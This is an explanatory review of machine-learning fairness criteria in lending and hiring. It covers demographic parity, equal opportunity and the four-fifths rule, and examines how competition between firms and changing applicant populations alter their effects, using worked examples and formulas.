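# Fairness of machine learning when decision-makers compete for a changing population

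## Fairness criteria, competing firms and changing populations

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people, usually groups that anti-discrimination law protects, such as women or ethnic minorities. Lenders use these models to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers, insurers and colleges use them similarly. Researchers have proposed various fairness criteria and methods for adjusting models to meet them, mostly for one decision-maker facing one set of applicants. In a real market, banks compete for the same applicants, and the applicants react to what the banks do. Some try elsewhere, some give up on borrowing, and some take a loan that leaves them richer or poorer.

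### From a score to a decision

A credit model takes what a lender knows about an applicant, such as income and payment history, and returns a score. A higher score means a better chance of repayment. The lender picks a cutoff and approves everyone above it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, work through this with FICO scores, which US lenders use to predict default. With a lower cutoff, the lender refuses fewer people who would have repaid but lends to more people who will default.

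The lender doesn't have to use the same cutoff for everyone. Hardt et al. propose a fairness adjustment that leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only this last step, setting a separate cutoff for each group.

### The criteria

Demographic parity, the simplest criterion, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to it from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender could choose carefully among the applicants in one group and more or less at random in the other, and still pass if the approval rates match. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on the second group. Second, where the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay.

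Their alternative, equal opportunity, applies the same comparison only to people who deserve selection. Among borrowers who would repay, each group should have the same chance of approval:

$$\Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, group A}) = \Pr(\text{approved} \mid \text{would repay, group B})$$

A perfect predictor always passes. One can state the same condition in terms of mistakes. The false-negative rate is the share of deserving people whom the model rejects, and equal opportunity holds when that rate is the same in both groups. (A stricter relative, equalized odds, also asks for equal approval rates among the people who would default.)

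A false-negative rate is hard to compute in practice because the lender has to know who would have repaid, and it finds that out only for the people it approved. Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, describe the same problem in hiring, where an employer learns whether a candidate was qualified only after hiring them. Demographic parity doesn't require this information, which may be part of its appeal.

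The last measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a firm hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.7. The usual threshold of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule", comes from US hiring guidelines. Under these guidelines, the EEOC (1978), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and some other federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines may not last, because they rely on an interpretation of the Civil Rights Act that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called unconstitutional.

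Even under the guidelines, the ratio was only a rule of thumb. Small differences can still count against an employer if they are statistically and practically significant, and large ones may not count if the numbers are tiny. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists turned this regulator's rule of thumb into a definition of discrimination, when courts give more weight to significance tests. They also point out that the ratio depends on which outcome one counts. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.99, yet the lender refuses members of the second group twice as often. Many technical papers also fix the denominator in advance as the rate for the majority or "privileged" group, whereas the guidelines use the rate for whichever group has the highest. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision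 Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) is a recent example of this.

An invented lender shows how the criteria come apart:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, but would default | 2 | 1 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Selection rate among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
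| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |

This lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly but fails demographic parity badly, with an impact ratio of 0.5 for group B. If it lowers the cutoff for group B until it approves 50 people there too, 28 of them would repay and 22 would default. Demographic parity then holds, with an impact ratio of 1, but equal opportunity fails because an applicant who would repay has a 93% chance of approval in group B and an 80% chance in group A. Which of the two policies is fairer depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay, which the table does not show.

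### One decision-maker, one fixed population

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) catalogue fairness definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and observe that researchers often leave the assumptions behind prediction-based decisions unstated. Two of these assumptions matter most here. As Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) point out in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, research usually considers a single decision-maker and assumes that the underlying population is stationary.

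To examine the first assumption, suppose a second lender opens with the same figures as the lender in the table, and everyone applies to both. Each approves 48 of the 60 deserving people in group A and 24 of the 30 in group B, so each satisfies equal opportunity. In group A the lenders refuse different people, 12 each, so all 60 get at least one offer. In group B they refuse the same six. This is quite possible if neither had enough data on group B and both bought the same model from an outside vendor, an example given in *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025). Deserving borrowers in group A then have a 100% chance of getting a loan from at least one lender, compared with 80% in group B, and neither lender could detect this gap from its own books.

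The second assumption fails just as easily. Suppose the original lender again has no competitors, until a rival starts offering cheaper loans to people with strong records, most of whom happen to be in group A. Thirty of the 48 good borrowers whom the first lender would have approved in group A go to the rival instead. The first lender keeps its model and its cutoffs. It now approves 20 of the 70 remaining applicants in group A, or about 29%, and still approves 25% in group B. Its impact ratio has risen from 0.5 to about 0.88, above the four-fifths line, although nobody in group B has received an extra loan. The lender also no longer satisfies equal opportunity, because it approves 18 of the 30 deserving applicants who remain in group A, or 60%, against 80% in group B. An auditor who compared the two years would record a large improvement on one criterion and a new violation of the other,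 although both changes came entirely from borrowers moving to the rival.

### How a population changes

Population composition (the mix of groups, qualifications and risks that a firm or market faces) can change in ways other than people moving to another firm.

When applicants move between firms, the market as a whole contains the same people, and only each firm's share of them changes. If groups move because firms treat them differently, the result is sorting. Dai et al. include sorting in a model of a job market with partial compliance, where only some employers follow a fairness policy. In one version, applicants choose employers at random. In another, the disadvantaged group prefers employers that have the policy and the advantaged group prefers those that do not. A similar problem in insurance is adverse selection, in which a uniform price attracts people who cost the insurer more than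 they pay and drives away those who cost less. The American hiring guidelines partly recognised the problem in 1978. Under the EEOC text, a bad ratio may not indicate adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual, and a good ratio may conceal adverse impact if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

People can also enter or leave the market. Zhang and Liu give the example of voice assistants that recognize native speakers' speech more accurately than non-native speakers'. If non-native speakers stop using an assistant, the company collects less of their speech to train the next version, which then works even worse for those who remain. This is a case of retraining feedback, a loop in which a company trains its model mostly on data from the people who already use it. Users who switch to a competitor's assistant that handles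 their accent have changed firms rather than left the market.

In the last kind of change, the same people stay in the population but their circumstances change. Repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record, and defaulting damages it. The 22 people in group B who would default under the lender's demographic parity policy would end the year with worse credit records, and if they applied again, the average score in group B would be lower than before. Zhang and Liu describe the same mechanism for equal opportunity, when a lender meets it by approving more of the weaker applicants in a group. Outside credit, qualifications can change because people decide whether training is worth the effort, given their chances of being selected afterwards.

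A lender that sees only its own applications could not easily tell these three cases apart, because in each it might see fewer strong applicants from group B this year than last. The missing applicants may have found a better loan from another lender, may have no loan at all, or may still be applying with a damaged credit record. These cases call for quite different responses, and distinguishing them requires following the same people across firms and over time.

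### The firm and the market

Firm-level fairness is a criterion that one checks on a single firm's decisions about its own applicants. Market-level fairness is a criterion that one checks on what people end up with after all the firms have decided; some researchers call it ecosystem or systemic fairness. Gradwohl and colleagues define a market version of equal opportunity, which they call equal opportunity under competition. For each group *a*, let

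$$D_a = \Pr(\text{at least one offer} \mid \text{would repay, group } a)$$

The market is fair in this sense when $D_A = D_B$, and the gap between them measures how far it falls short. In the example of the two lenders, the gap was 20 percentage points. The definition treats one offer as equal to five and leaves out interest rates, which is a significant simplification for a market where people shop around. The paper's more general framework does let a borrower's benefit depend on the number of offers.

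A market can also be fair overall while each firm in it looks unfair. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) illustrates this with two firms and two types of customer. About 20% of each type go without the product, so the market treats the types alike. But one firm serves almost entirely the first type and the other firm the second, so a regulator inspecting either firm would find a lopsided customer list.

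That paper uses "local" for the firm and "global" for the market. Dai and his co-authors use the two words more narrowly, as does the rest of this discussion. Both of their policies apply to individual employers, but they differ in the population used for comparison. Suppose group B makes up 25% of the population but only 15% of the applicants to a particular employer. Under local parity the employer gives group B 15% of its jobs, matching the group's share of applicants, while under global parity it gives them 25%, matching their share of the population. The two policies are nearly the same when applicants choose employers at random, and they diverge as applicants sort themselves among employers. Lawyers face a similar choice. Watkins and colleagues imagine a claim that women are under-represented among firefighters serving Brooklyn, and ask whether the right comparison is with the population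 of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City, from which the firefighters come. They conclude that the answer depends on the facts of the case and can't be found by formula.

### Parity and welfare

All the criteria so far compare groups without measuring how well off anyone is, so a firm can close a gap by taking something away from the group that has more. The lender in the table could reach demographic parity by cutting its approvals in group A from 50 to 25. Twenty-five people would lose their loans and nobody in group B would gain one. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The same problem arises across a whole market. The pricing paper notes that its market-level criterion is perfectly satisfied when every customer opts out, and recommends that any policy relying on it also include some measure of economic activity.

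A second gap between parity and welfare is that approval does not always benefit the person approved. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) illustrates this with loans. Borrowers who repay benefit from approval, while those who default may be worse off than if the lender had turned them down. Two groups with equal approval rates can therefore fare very differently.

Gradwohl and his co-authors use a framework that builds welfare into the fairness criterion. A researcher specifies how much each outcome is worth to each person, then checks whether average welfare is the same in both groups. Demographic parity is the special case in which every approval is worth one unit and every refusal nothing. In equal opportunity, approvals are worth one unit to people who would repay and nothing to anyone else. The framework makes these hidden value judgements visible and lets a researcher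 count a default as a loss. But two groups can be equally badly off, so judging an intervention requires knowing each group's level of welfare before and after, as well as the gap between them.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions with several methods, which can establish different things even when done well. A mathematical proof can show that an outcome is possible or unavoidable under stated assumptions, but not how often real markets meet those assumptions. Simulations can handle many firms and applicants reacting to one another, where equations become unmanageable. Dai and colleagues chose simulations for this reason, but they warn that their model is not a realistic picture of the labour market and do not offer it as policy advice. In experiments with competing learning systems, researchers train actual models on the data of the users each one attracts. This tests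 whether a predicted feedback loop appears with real algorithms, though the researchers usually still have to program how users choose. Records of deployed systems can show how often real people were rejected everywhere they applied, but seldom what would have happened under a different rule. The best evidence for that comes from a market in which a law or the degree of competition changed, especially if a similar market nearby kept its old rules and can be used for comparison. Interviews with compliance staff, auditors and recruiters give little idea of the size of any effect, but they can reveal which criterion a firm applies in practice and to which pool of applicants.

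## Models of one decision-maker whose decisions change the population

A firm's decisions can change the people it judges even when it has no competitors. Researchers first studied this in models with only one lender and two groups of applicants. Their results are the baseline for judging the effects of competition.

### How approval can lower a group's credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether demographic parity and equal opportunity leave the disadvantaged group better off once the loans come due. In their model, repayment changes a borrower's credit score by $c_+$ points and default changes it by $c_-$, a negative number. An applicant with score $x$ has a chance $\rho(x)$ of repaying, so approval changes that person's score on average by

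$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

Applicants whom the lender refuses keep the score they had. The average change for the whole group is then

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau(x)$ is the share of those people whom the lender approves.

A default usually lowers an applicant's score by more than a repayment raises it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, the same ratio as in the earlier paper. With those figures, approval raises an applicant's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds (150/225).

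The invented lender from the earlier table shows what this does to a group. Under its original policy, group B had 24 repayments and one default, which add 24 × 75 − 150 = 1,650 points and raise the average score of the 100 applicants by 16.5. Under demographic parity, the group had 28 repayments and 22 defaults, which change the total by 2,100 − 3,300 = −1,200 points and lower the average by 12. Group A gains 33 points on average under both policies, so the gap in average scores grows by 45 points with the parity rule and by 16.5 without it.

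Approving more people can help applicants, because lenders tend to be stricter than their applicants' interests require. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 5/6, about 83%. The lender would expect to lose money on an applicant with a 75% chance, but approval would raise that applicant's expected score by about 19 points. A fairness rule helps if it leads the lender to approve people between 67% and 83%, and hurts if it leads the lender to approve people well below that range.

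Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the lender approves, and call the result an "outcome curve". The curve rises at first, since the strongest applicants get loans first, then peaks and eventually drops below zero. In their terms, a lender causes active harm if the average change is below zero, and relative harm if the group does worse than it would have under a lender that cared only about profit. Such a lender never causes active harm in their model, because they assume it is stricter than the borrowers' interests require. That assumption seems reasonable for ordinary loans but less so for a lender that makes money from late fees.

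How far a parity rule pushes the lender along the curve depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B is small, the most profitable way to equalize approval rates is to raise group B's rate almost to group A's, because lowering group A's rate would turn away many profitable customers. Demographic parity is therefore more likely to overshoot when the minority is smaller. Equal opportunity can overshoot for the same reason.

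Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the group with the lower approval rate. Suppose a profit-seeking lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, but the good borrowers in group B have such high scores that it approves 90% of them, compared with 80% of the good borrowers in group A. To equalize the approval rates for good borrowers, the lender may well cut lending to group B. Demographic parity can't have this effect as long as group B starts with the lower approval rate. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity does harm and equal opportunity helps, and settings in which the reverse is true, so neither criterion is safer in general.

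They suggest aiming at the outcome directly instead. The lender would choose the approval rate for group B that raises the group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. This avoids loans to people who would probably default, but the lender must predict how a loan will affect a borrower as well as whether the borrower will repay.

### Qualifications over many rounds

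The calculation above covers a single round of lending. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, let the rounds continue and reached a more favourable verdict on fairness rules. They track the average chance of repayment in each group, $\mu_t$, and update it after every round:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p_+\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p_+)$$

Here $p_+$ is the share of the group that gets loans and $\mu_+$ is the average chance of repayment among the recipients. The factor $\beta$ is usually below 1, to reflect the damage from defaults, and $\nu$ is the level towards which people drift without access to credit.

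In this model, a lender that maximizes its returns separately for each group can drive the two groups permanently apart. Any fairness rule in the class that Williams and Kolter study, which includes demographic parity and equal opportunity, brings the groups to the same average, provided the lender estimates repayment chances correctly. If the lender misjudges the two groups by different amounts, the groups never converge except in trivial cases, even under a fair policy.

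Williams and Kolter disagree with Liu and colleagues partly because their models make different assumptions about refusal. In Liu and colleagues' 2018 model, a refused applicant loses nothing, so extra loans to weak applicants can only do damage. Williams and Kolter treat refusal as a harm in itself, which makes a rule that spreads credit more widely look better. The two papers also measure success differently, which matters because groups can converge on a bad outcome. If a lender in the second model approves everyone and $\beta$ is 0.9, each group's average chance of repayment falls by a tenth every round, and the groups end up equal but with nobody able to repay.

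The papers' results on measurement error are compatible, though they too seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues show that if a lender underestimates group B's scores, it lends the group too little, and a fairness rule is then more likely to improve on profit-seeking. A rule can do this without ever making the groups equal, so the later result can also hold.

### Groups that leave

So far everyone stays in the population. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, let people leave when a model serves them badly. For group $k$, the expected number of users in the next period is

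$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\pi_k(t) + \beta_k$$

where $\pi_k(t)$ is the share of existing users who stay and $\beta_k$ is the number of new arrivals. (These symbols have nothing to do with the $\pi$ and $\beta$ above.) What makes people stay depends on the product. For speech recognition it may be accuracy, and for loans it may be approval.

A small difference in retention can produce a large difference in group size. Suppose 100 new users from each group join a speech service every month, and the service retains 95% of group A and 90% of group B each month. Group A settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000 users and group B at 100/0.10 = 1,000. If the company now retrains its model to minimize the average error over all users, group A counts twice as much as group B. If retention then moves to 96% and 85%, the groups settle at 2,500 and about 667, and group B counts even less at the next retraining. Zhang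 and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, once the ratio of the group sizes starts to change, it keeps changing in the same direction.

The feedback loop in the main proof occurs even if the company knows exactly how each group's data are distributed, because a smaller group has less weight in the objective the company tries to minimize. The loop therefore doesn't require a shortage of data, though people often describe this kind of retraining feedback as a result of one.

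The loop continues under demographic parity, equal opportunity, or a single cutoff for everyone. Under each of these rules, choosing the cutoff for one group fixes the cutoff for the other, so the company has to compromise between the groups, and the compromise shifts towards the larger one. In this model, the groups compete because the rule links their cutoffs. A company free to set the two cutoffs separately would minimize each group's errors, and group size would not matter.

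When accuracy determines whether people leave, equalizing the error rate does work. People then leave both groups at the same rate, and in the long run the ratio of the groups matches the ratio of new arrivals. In simulations with artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that the other three rules left a service consisting mostly of one group, in some cases the group with fewer arrivals. More generally, they advise equalizing whatever makes people leave. But a company may not know what that is. Equal error rates also protect only the ratio of the groups, so a company could meet the rule by serving group A worse, and lose users from both.

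### A simulated lender over thousands of rounds

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these effects in a simulated market with a single lender. Its population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women is based on US census data. The men start out wealthier, but default risk ranges from 5% to 25% in both groups, with the same average. Borrowers become richer when they repay a loan. A group applies more often when its wealth rises relative to the population's, and each approval briefly encourages more applications from the same group.

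The lender learns its policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Palit and colleagues compared a learner that treats the population as fixed with one that accounts for the population's response. The first usually ended up approving nearly everyone, so the second gives more informative results. They gave the second learner either an equal opportunity goal, based on approval rates among creditworthy applicants, or an outcome goal, based on the average wealth of men and women. Each goal came in three versions: minimize the gap between the groups, maximize the figure for the worse-off group, or maximize the sum of the two groups' figures. Each lender trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps and then operated for another 3,000, and they repeated each run ten times. The wealth gap started at 13 in the simulator's units.

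| Lender's goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Richer group | Men / women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | Men | – |
| Equal opportunity, penalize gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | Men | 24% / 21% |
| Equal opportunity, help worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | Men | 26% / 15% |
| Equal wealth, penalize gap (adjustable penalty) | 1.30 | 72 | Men | 0% / 0% |
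| Equal wealth, penalize gap (fixed penalty) | 4.91 | 47 | Men | 1% / 1% |
| Equal wealth, help worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | Women | 0% / 0% |

Equal opportunity with a gap penalty made hardly any difference. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, so the penalty shrank to almost nothing and the lender then behaved much like one that maximized only profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received about four times as many loans. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked early and then fell to 1.8%. Across the three equal opportunity versions, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan.

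In Palit and colleagues' results, the outcome goal left a smaller wealth gap than equal opportunity only when the lender penalized the gap itself. When the lender tried to help the worse-off group, it overshot and left women further ahead of men than men had been ahead of women under the lender with no fairness goal. Maximizing the sum of the two groups' wealth also left a large gap of 1,956 in women's favour. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that long-term fairness requires parity of outcomes instead of parity of decisions.

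The cost of outcome parity also depends on the version. The paper's headline figure, that the lender keeps two thirds of its maximum profit, comes from a version in which the researchers fixed the size of the penalty in advance. When the penalty adjusted during operation, as it did for the other goals, profit fell to 1.30 million, less than a fifth of what the lender earned under equal opportunity. Some of the other results varied widely between runs. For example, the gap of 208 in the table has a standard deviation of about 1,300.

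The simulator leaves out the harm that worried Liu and colleagues, because defaulting doesn't leave a borrower poorer than before. Palit and colleagues describe their equal opportunity result as a case of the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues found in 2018, but the mechanism is different. In the simulator, women fall behind because they apply less. Since lending can't hurt anyone there, a goal that gets loans to everybody is bound to look good. A lender that refused everyone would do even better on the gap by keeping it at 13.

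### When a fairer policy also suits the lender

When the population is fixed, making lending fairer usually reduces the lender's profit. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether this still holds once the loans have changed the borrowers. They argue that a slightly lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group can raise the lender's later profit and give more of that group access to credit. Approving an applicant at the lender's break-even point, or slightly below it, costs the lender almost nothing today. A borrower who repays gets a higher score and becomes a profitable customer next time, while the lender can refuse further loans to one who defaults.

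They tested this on the Federal Reserve's credit score data for white and Black consumers, with 500,000 simulated applicants. Repayment added 75 points to an applicant's score, default took away 150 and refusal took away 50. The lender gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1, and the measure of unfairness was the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Any weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight would have made the lender or the worse-off group better off without making the other worse off. At a weight of about 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants had fallen from about 655 to 580, and the cutoff for white applicants had not changed. When repayment added 150 points, every weight below 0.27 was a poor choice.

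When the lender instead tried to shrink the difference between the two refusal rates, which amounts to demographic parity, it also raised the cutoff for white applicants. They made up 88% of the population, and the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, so it did best with no weight on fairness.

Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's accuracy can improve while its borrowers do worse. This can happen when refusing a good borrower counts as an error. A borrower who defaults drops to a lower score, so refusing that person next time is more likely to be correct. In an extreme test where scores could fall after a default but never rise, lending more to Black applicants improved the lender's later accuracy while those applicants' average chance of repayment declined. This false improvement disappeared when they measured the lender's profit and loss on the loans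 it made. Like Liu and colleagues, they studied only one round of change.

### The effort needed after a rejection

People can also respond to a refusal by improving their application, and this may be harder for one group than for another. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, give the example of two similar applicants turned down by a lender. One needs $200 more income to get a loan and the other needs $400. If the applicants who need the larger increase come mostly from one group, that group will find it harder to get a loan after a refusal, and comparing approval rates won't reveal this.

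Fang and colleagues measure effort as the smallest change that would bring an applicant up to the approval line. In mortgage data, they found that rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model met standard fairness criteria. Training the model with a penalty on this gap cut it by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions. A second version also accounted for how one change affects another, as when a higher income lowers an applicant's debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but it harmed the predictions more and raised expected losses on the loans.

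This way of measuring effort assumes that the approval line is fixed. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) drops that assumption. Recourse is advice to rejected applicants on the easiest change that would get them accepted. In this model, applicants compete with each other for a fixed share of places at one decision-maker, and there are no rival firms.

Suppose a college has 40 places and 100 applicants, 40 of whom score above 600. The college tells 30 of the others how to reach 600, and all 30 succeed. The original 40 still score higher, so the college admits the same people, and the 30 gain nothing from their effort. In Jabbari's experiments on four real and two artificial datasets, advice aimed at the old cutoff likewise took applicants effort to follow and barely improved their chances.

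Jabbari's method predicts how far the cutoff will rise, then chooses whom to advise and what score each person should aim for. Individual targets achieved the highest success rates but required a lot of effort. A single higher target for everyone often achieved more for the effort required. In one test on Californian income data, both approaches got about half of the rejected applicants accepted, with an average effort of 1.11 for individual targets and 0.61 for the common one. The method does not account for fairness between groups, and men benefited more than women in one experiment on census data. Among rejected applicants who could have reached the original cutoff, it advised about 84% of men and 67% of women. It raised the acceptance rate by about 23 percentage points for all rejected men and 11 for all rejected women.

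These success rates count only people who began with a rejection. The number of places is fixed, so each of them who later gets in takes a place someone else would have had. With places for 40% of applicants, at most two thirds of the rejected could ever succeed, and only if everyone accepted the first time lost their place.

### No second lender

In all of these models, an applicant whom the firm refuses cannot apply to another firm. The verdict on demographic parity, which led to 21 extra defaults in group B, depends heavily on this assumption. If another lender would have made those people the same loans, they would have defaulted there instead, and their credit scores would have fallen just as far. The policy would only have moved the losses from one lender to the other. The average fall of 12 points measures the effect of the policy only if these borrowers would otherwise have had no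 loan.

The retention model likewise treats users who switch to a rival service the same as users who give up. A rejected mortgage applicant may find it easier to try a lender with a lower cutoff than to earn another $400.

A second lender could also take away the reward that Valdrighi and colleagues identify. Their lender profits from a marginal applicant because that person comes back with a better score. With competition, the first lender bears the risk of default, and a rival can then offer the successful borrower a cheaper loan. The borrower still gains, but the first lender has less reason to lend to marginal applicants.

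These models also leave out rivals' reactions. When a real lender lowers its cutoff for group B, some of the people it approves stop applying elsewhere, so the other lenders face a different mix of applicants. They may then change their own cutoffs, which changes the first lender's applicants.

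## Mathematical results on fair classifiers used side by side

Two lenders can each satisfy equal opportunity while deserving borrowers in one group are less likely than those in the other to get a loan from at least one of them. This happened in the earlier example, where the lenders refused different people in group A but the same people in group B. Gradwohl and colleagues work out how large this gap can be, what causes it, and how it changes when each lender corrects its own model. They assume a fixed population, in which credit scores don't change and borrowers and lenders don't react to one another.

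### How correlation produces a gap

Suppose both lenders decide on the same deserving borrowers. Lender 1 rejects a share $\beta_1$ of them and lender 2 a share $\beta_2$. Each lender satisfies equal opportunity, so its false-negative rate is the same in both groups. But the criterion doesn't restrict how often the two lenders reject the same person. The correlation $\rho_a$ between their decisions on deserving borrowers in group $a$ measures this overlap. It is 1 if the lenders always agree, 0 if their decisions are unrelated, and negative if they tend to reject different people.

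The share of deserving borrowers in group $a$ whom both lenders reject is

$$\beta_1\beta_2 + \rho_a\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\beta_i(1-\beta_i)}$$

The first term is the share that both would reject by chance if their decisions were unrelated. The second is the covariance of the two decisions, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of lender $i$'s decision (counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0). Everyone else gets at least one offer, so

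$$D_a = 1 - \beta_1\beta_2 - \rho_a\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Only $\rho_a$ differs between the groups. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives Gradwohl and colleagues' first proposition:

$$|D_A - D_B| = \sigma_1\sigma_2\,|\rho_A - \rho_B|$$

If both lenders have a false-negative rate of 0.2, then $\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0.16$. The table compares a shared classifier, which always gives both lenders the same answer, with independent classifiers.

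| Classifiers for group A | Classifiers for group B | Group A with no offer | Group B with no offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Independent | Shared | 4% | 20% | 16 points |
| Shared | Shared | 20% | 20% | 0 |

So a shared classifier doesn't create a gap if the lenders use it for everyone. The gap arises when correlation is higher in one group than in the other. The last row satisfies equal opportunity under competition, but group B is no better off than in the middle row, and five times as many deserving people in group A go without a loan.

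The gap can exceed 16 points if the lenders' rejections in group A are negatively correlated. With these false-negative rates, the maximum is 20 points. The earlier example reached that maximum because everyone in group A got at least one offer, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.25 in that group.

### Correlation without a shared vendor

Correlation can also differ between groups when lenders share neither a model nor data. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example of this, although it doesn't describe it in terms of correlation. Everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of approval. Half of group A is highly qualified and certain of approval, and the other half has a 50% chance. The average is 75% in both groups, so a single decision-maker treats them equally.

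If everyone applies twice, with independent decisions each time, 93.75% of group B get at least one approval. In group A, 87.5% do, because the strong half is always approved and 75% of the weaker half get at least one approval. The weaker half gets all of group A's rejections, so the same person is rejected twice more often than in group B. The correlation between the two decisions is one third in group A and zero in group B, and the formula gives the same gap of 6.25 points.

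Dwork and Ilvento don't regard this as seriously unfair. The second application brought everyone's chances closer together, and a decision-maker would have to ignore real differences within group A to remove the gap. A market-level gap can therefore arise from accurate information about individuals as well as from a poor model of one group. The formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, which would call for different responses.

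### Whether more lenders help

A gap can widen as lenders enter the market, even though each new lender gives a rejected borrower another chance. Dwork and Ilvento examine this with college admissions, using individual fairness, a criterion that compares people instead of groups. Two students' chances of admission may differ by no more than their qualifications do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two students' qualifications differ by 0.1, and each college independently admits the stronger student with a 30% chance and the weaker with a 20% chance. Each college is fair by this standard. If both students apply to the same two colleges, their chances of at least one place are 51% and 36%, so the difference grows from 10 points to 15. It is about 16 points with five colleges and 8 points with ten.

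The difference eventually shrinks towards zero because both students become almost certain of a place. Dwork and Ilvento also found a case in which it stays within the permitted amount when another fair college is added. This happens if every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere and the new college gives every student at least an even chance too.

A similar calculation applies to lenders that are unfair on their own. Suppose a lender rejects 30% of deserving borrowers in group B and 20% in group A, and an independent lender with the same rates opens. The shares of deserving borrowers without an offer fall to 9% and 4%, which halves the gap from 10 points to 5. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) also reports a smaller gap in a simulated credit market with several firms than for each firm operating alone.

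But if the two lenders each reject 90% of one group and 80% of the other, the gap grows from 10 points to 17, although more people in both groups get loans. *Systemic Fairness* suggests that policymakers encourage competition where approval thresholds are very high. This looks doubtful as a general rule, because adding a lender that is as strict as the existing one and decides independently could widen the gap.

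Independent decisions are the favourable case. If $n$ lenders share a classifier for group B but decide independently about group A, the share of deserving borrowers with no offer is $\beta - \beta^n$ higher in group B, where $\beta$ is each lender's false-negative rate. When $\beta$ is 0.2, this gap is 16 percentage points for two lenders, 19.2 for three, and close to 20 for more. Gradwohl and colleagues conclude that more competitors can worsen inequity, but the gap widens here only because group A does better. In group B, 20% of deserving borrowers have no offer, however many lenders there are.

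### Unequal access to lenders

The calculations so far assume that everyone applies to every lender. Gradwohl and colleagues' second proposition drops that assumption. Let $\gamma_a$ be the share of deserving borrowers in group $a$ whom both lenders serve, while the rest deal with only one. If the lenders make independent decisions and each has a false-negative rate of $\beta$, the share of the group without an offer is

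$$\gamma_a\beta^2 + (1-\gamma_a)\beta = \beta - \gamma_a\,\beta(1-\beta)$$

and the gap between the groups is $\beta(1-\beta)\,|\gamma_A - \gamma_B|$.

Suppose 90% of group A but only 40% of group B have access to both lenders, perhaps because one has few branches where group B lives. With $\beta = 0.2$, 5.6% of deserving borrowers in group A and 13.6% in group B end up without a loan. Neither lender treats the groups differently, and even a regulator that compared their models would find nothing wrong. Helping people in group B apply to the second lender would be a more direct remedy than adjusting the classifiers.

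### What a second offer is worth

Equal opportunity under competition does not count a second offer, but Gradwohl and colleagues also consider borrowers who value one offer at 1 and two offers at $k$.

Uneven correlation then matters less, because two fair lenders make the same total number of offers to each group. Each lender in the example approves 80 of the 100 deserving borrowers in each group, so each group gets 160 offers. Correlation affects only how those offers are spread among the borrowers. With a shared classifier, 80 people in group B get two offers each and 20 get none. With independent classifiers, 64 people in group A get two offers, 32 get one and 4 get none.

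| Value of two offers ($k$) | Total value, group A | Total value, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 128 | 120 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 2.5 | 192 | 200 |

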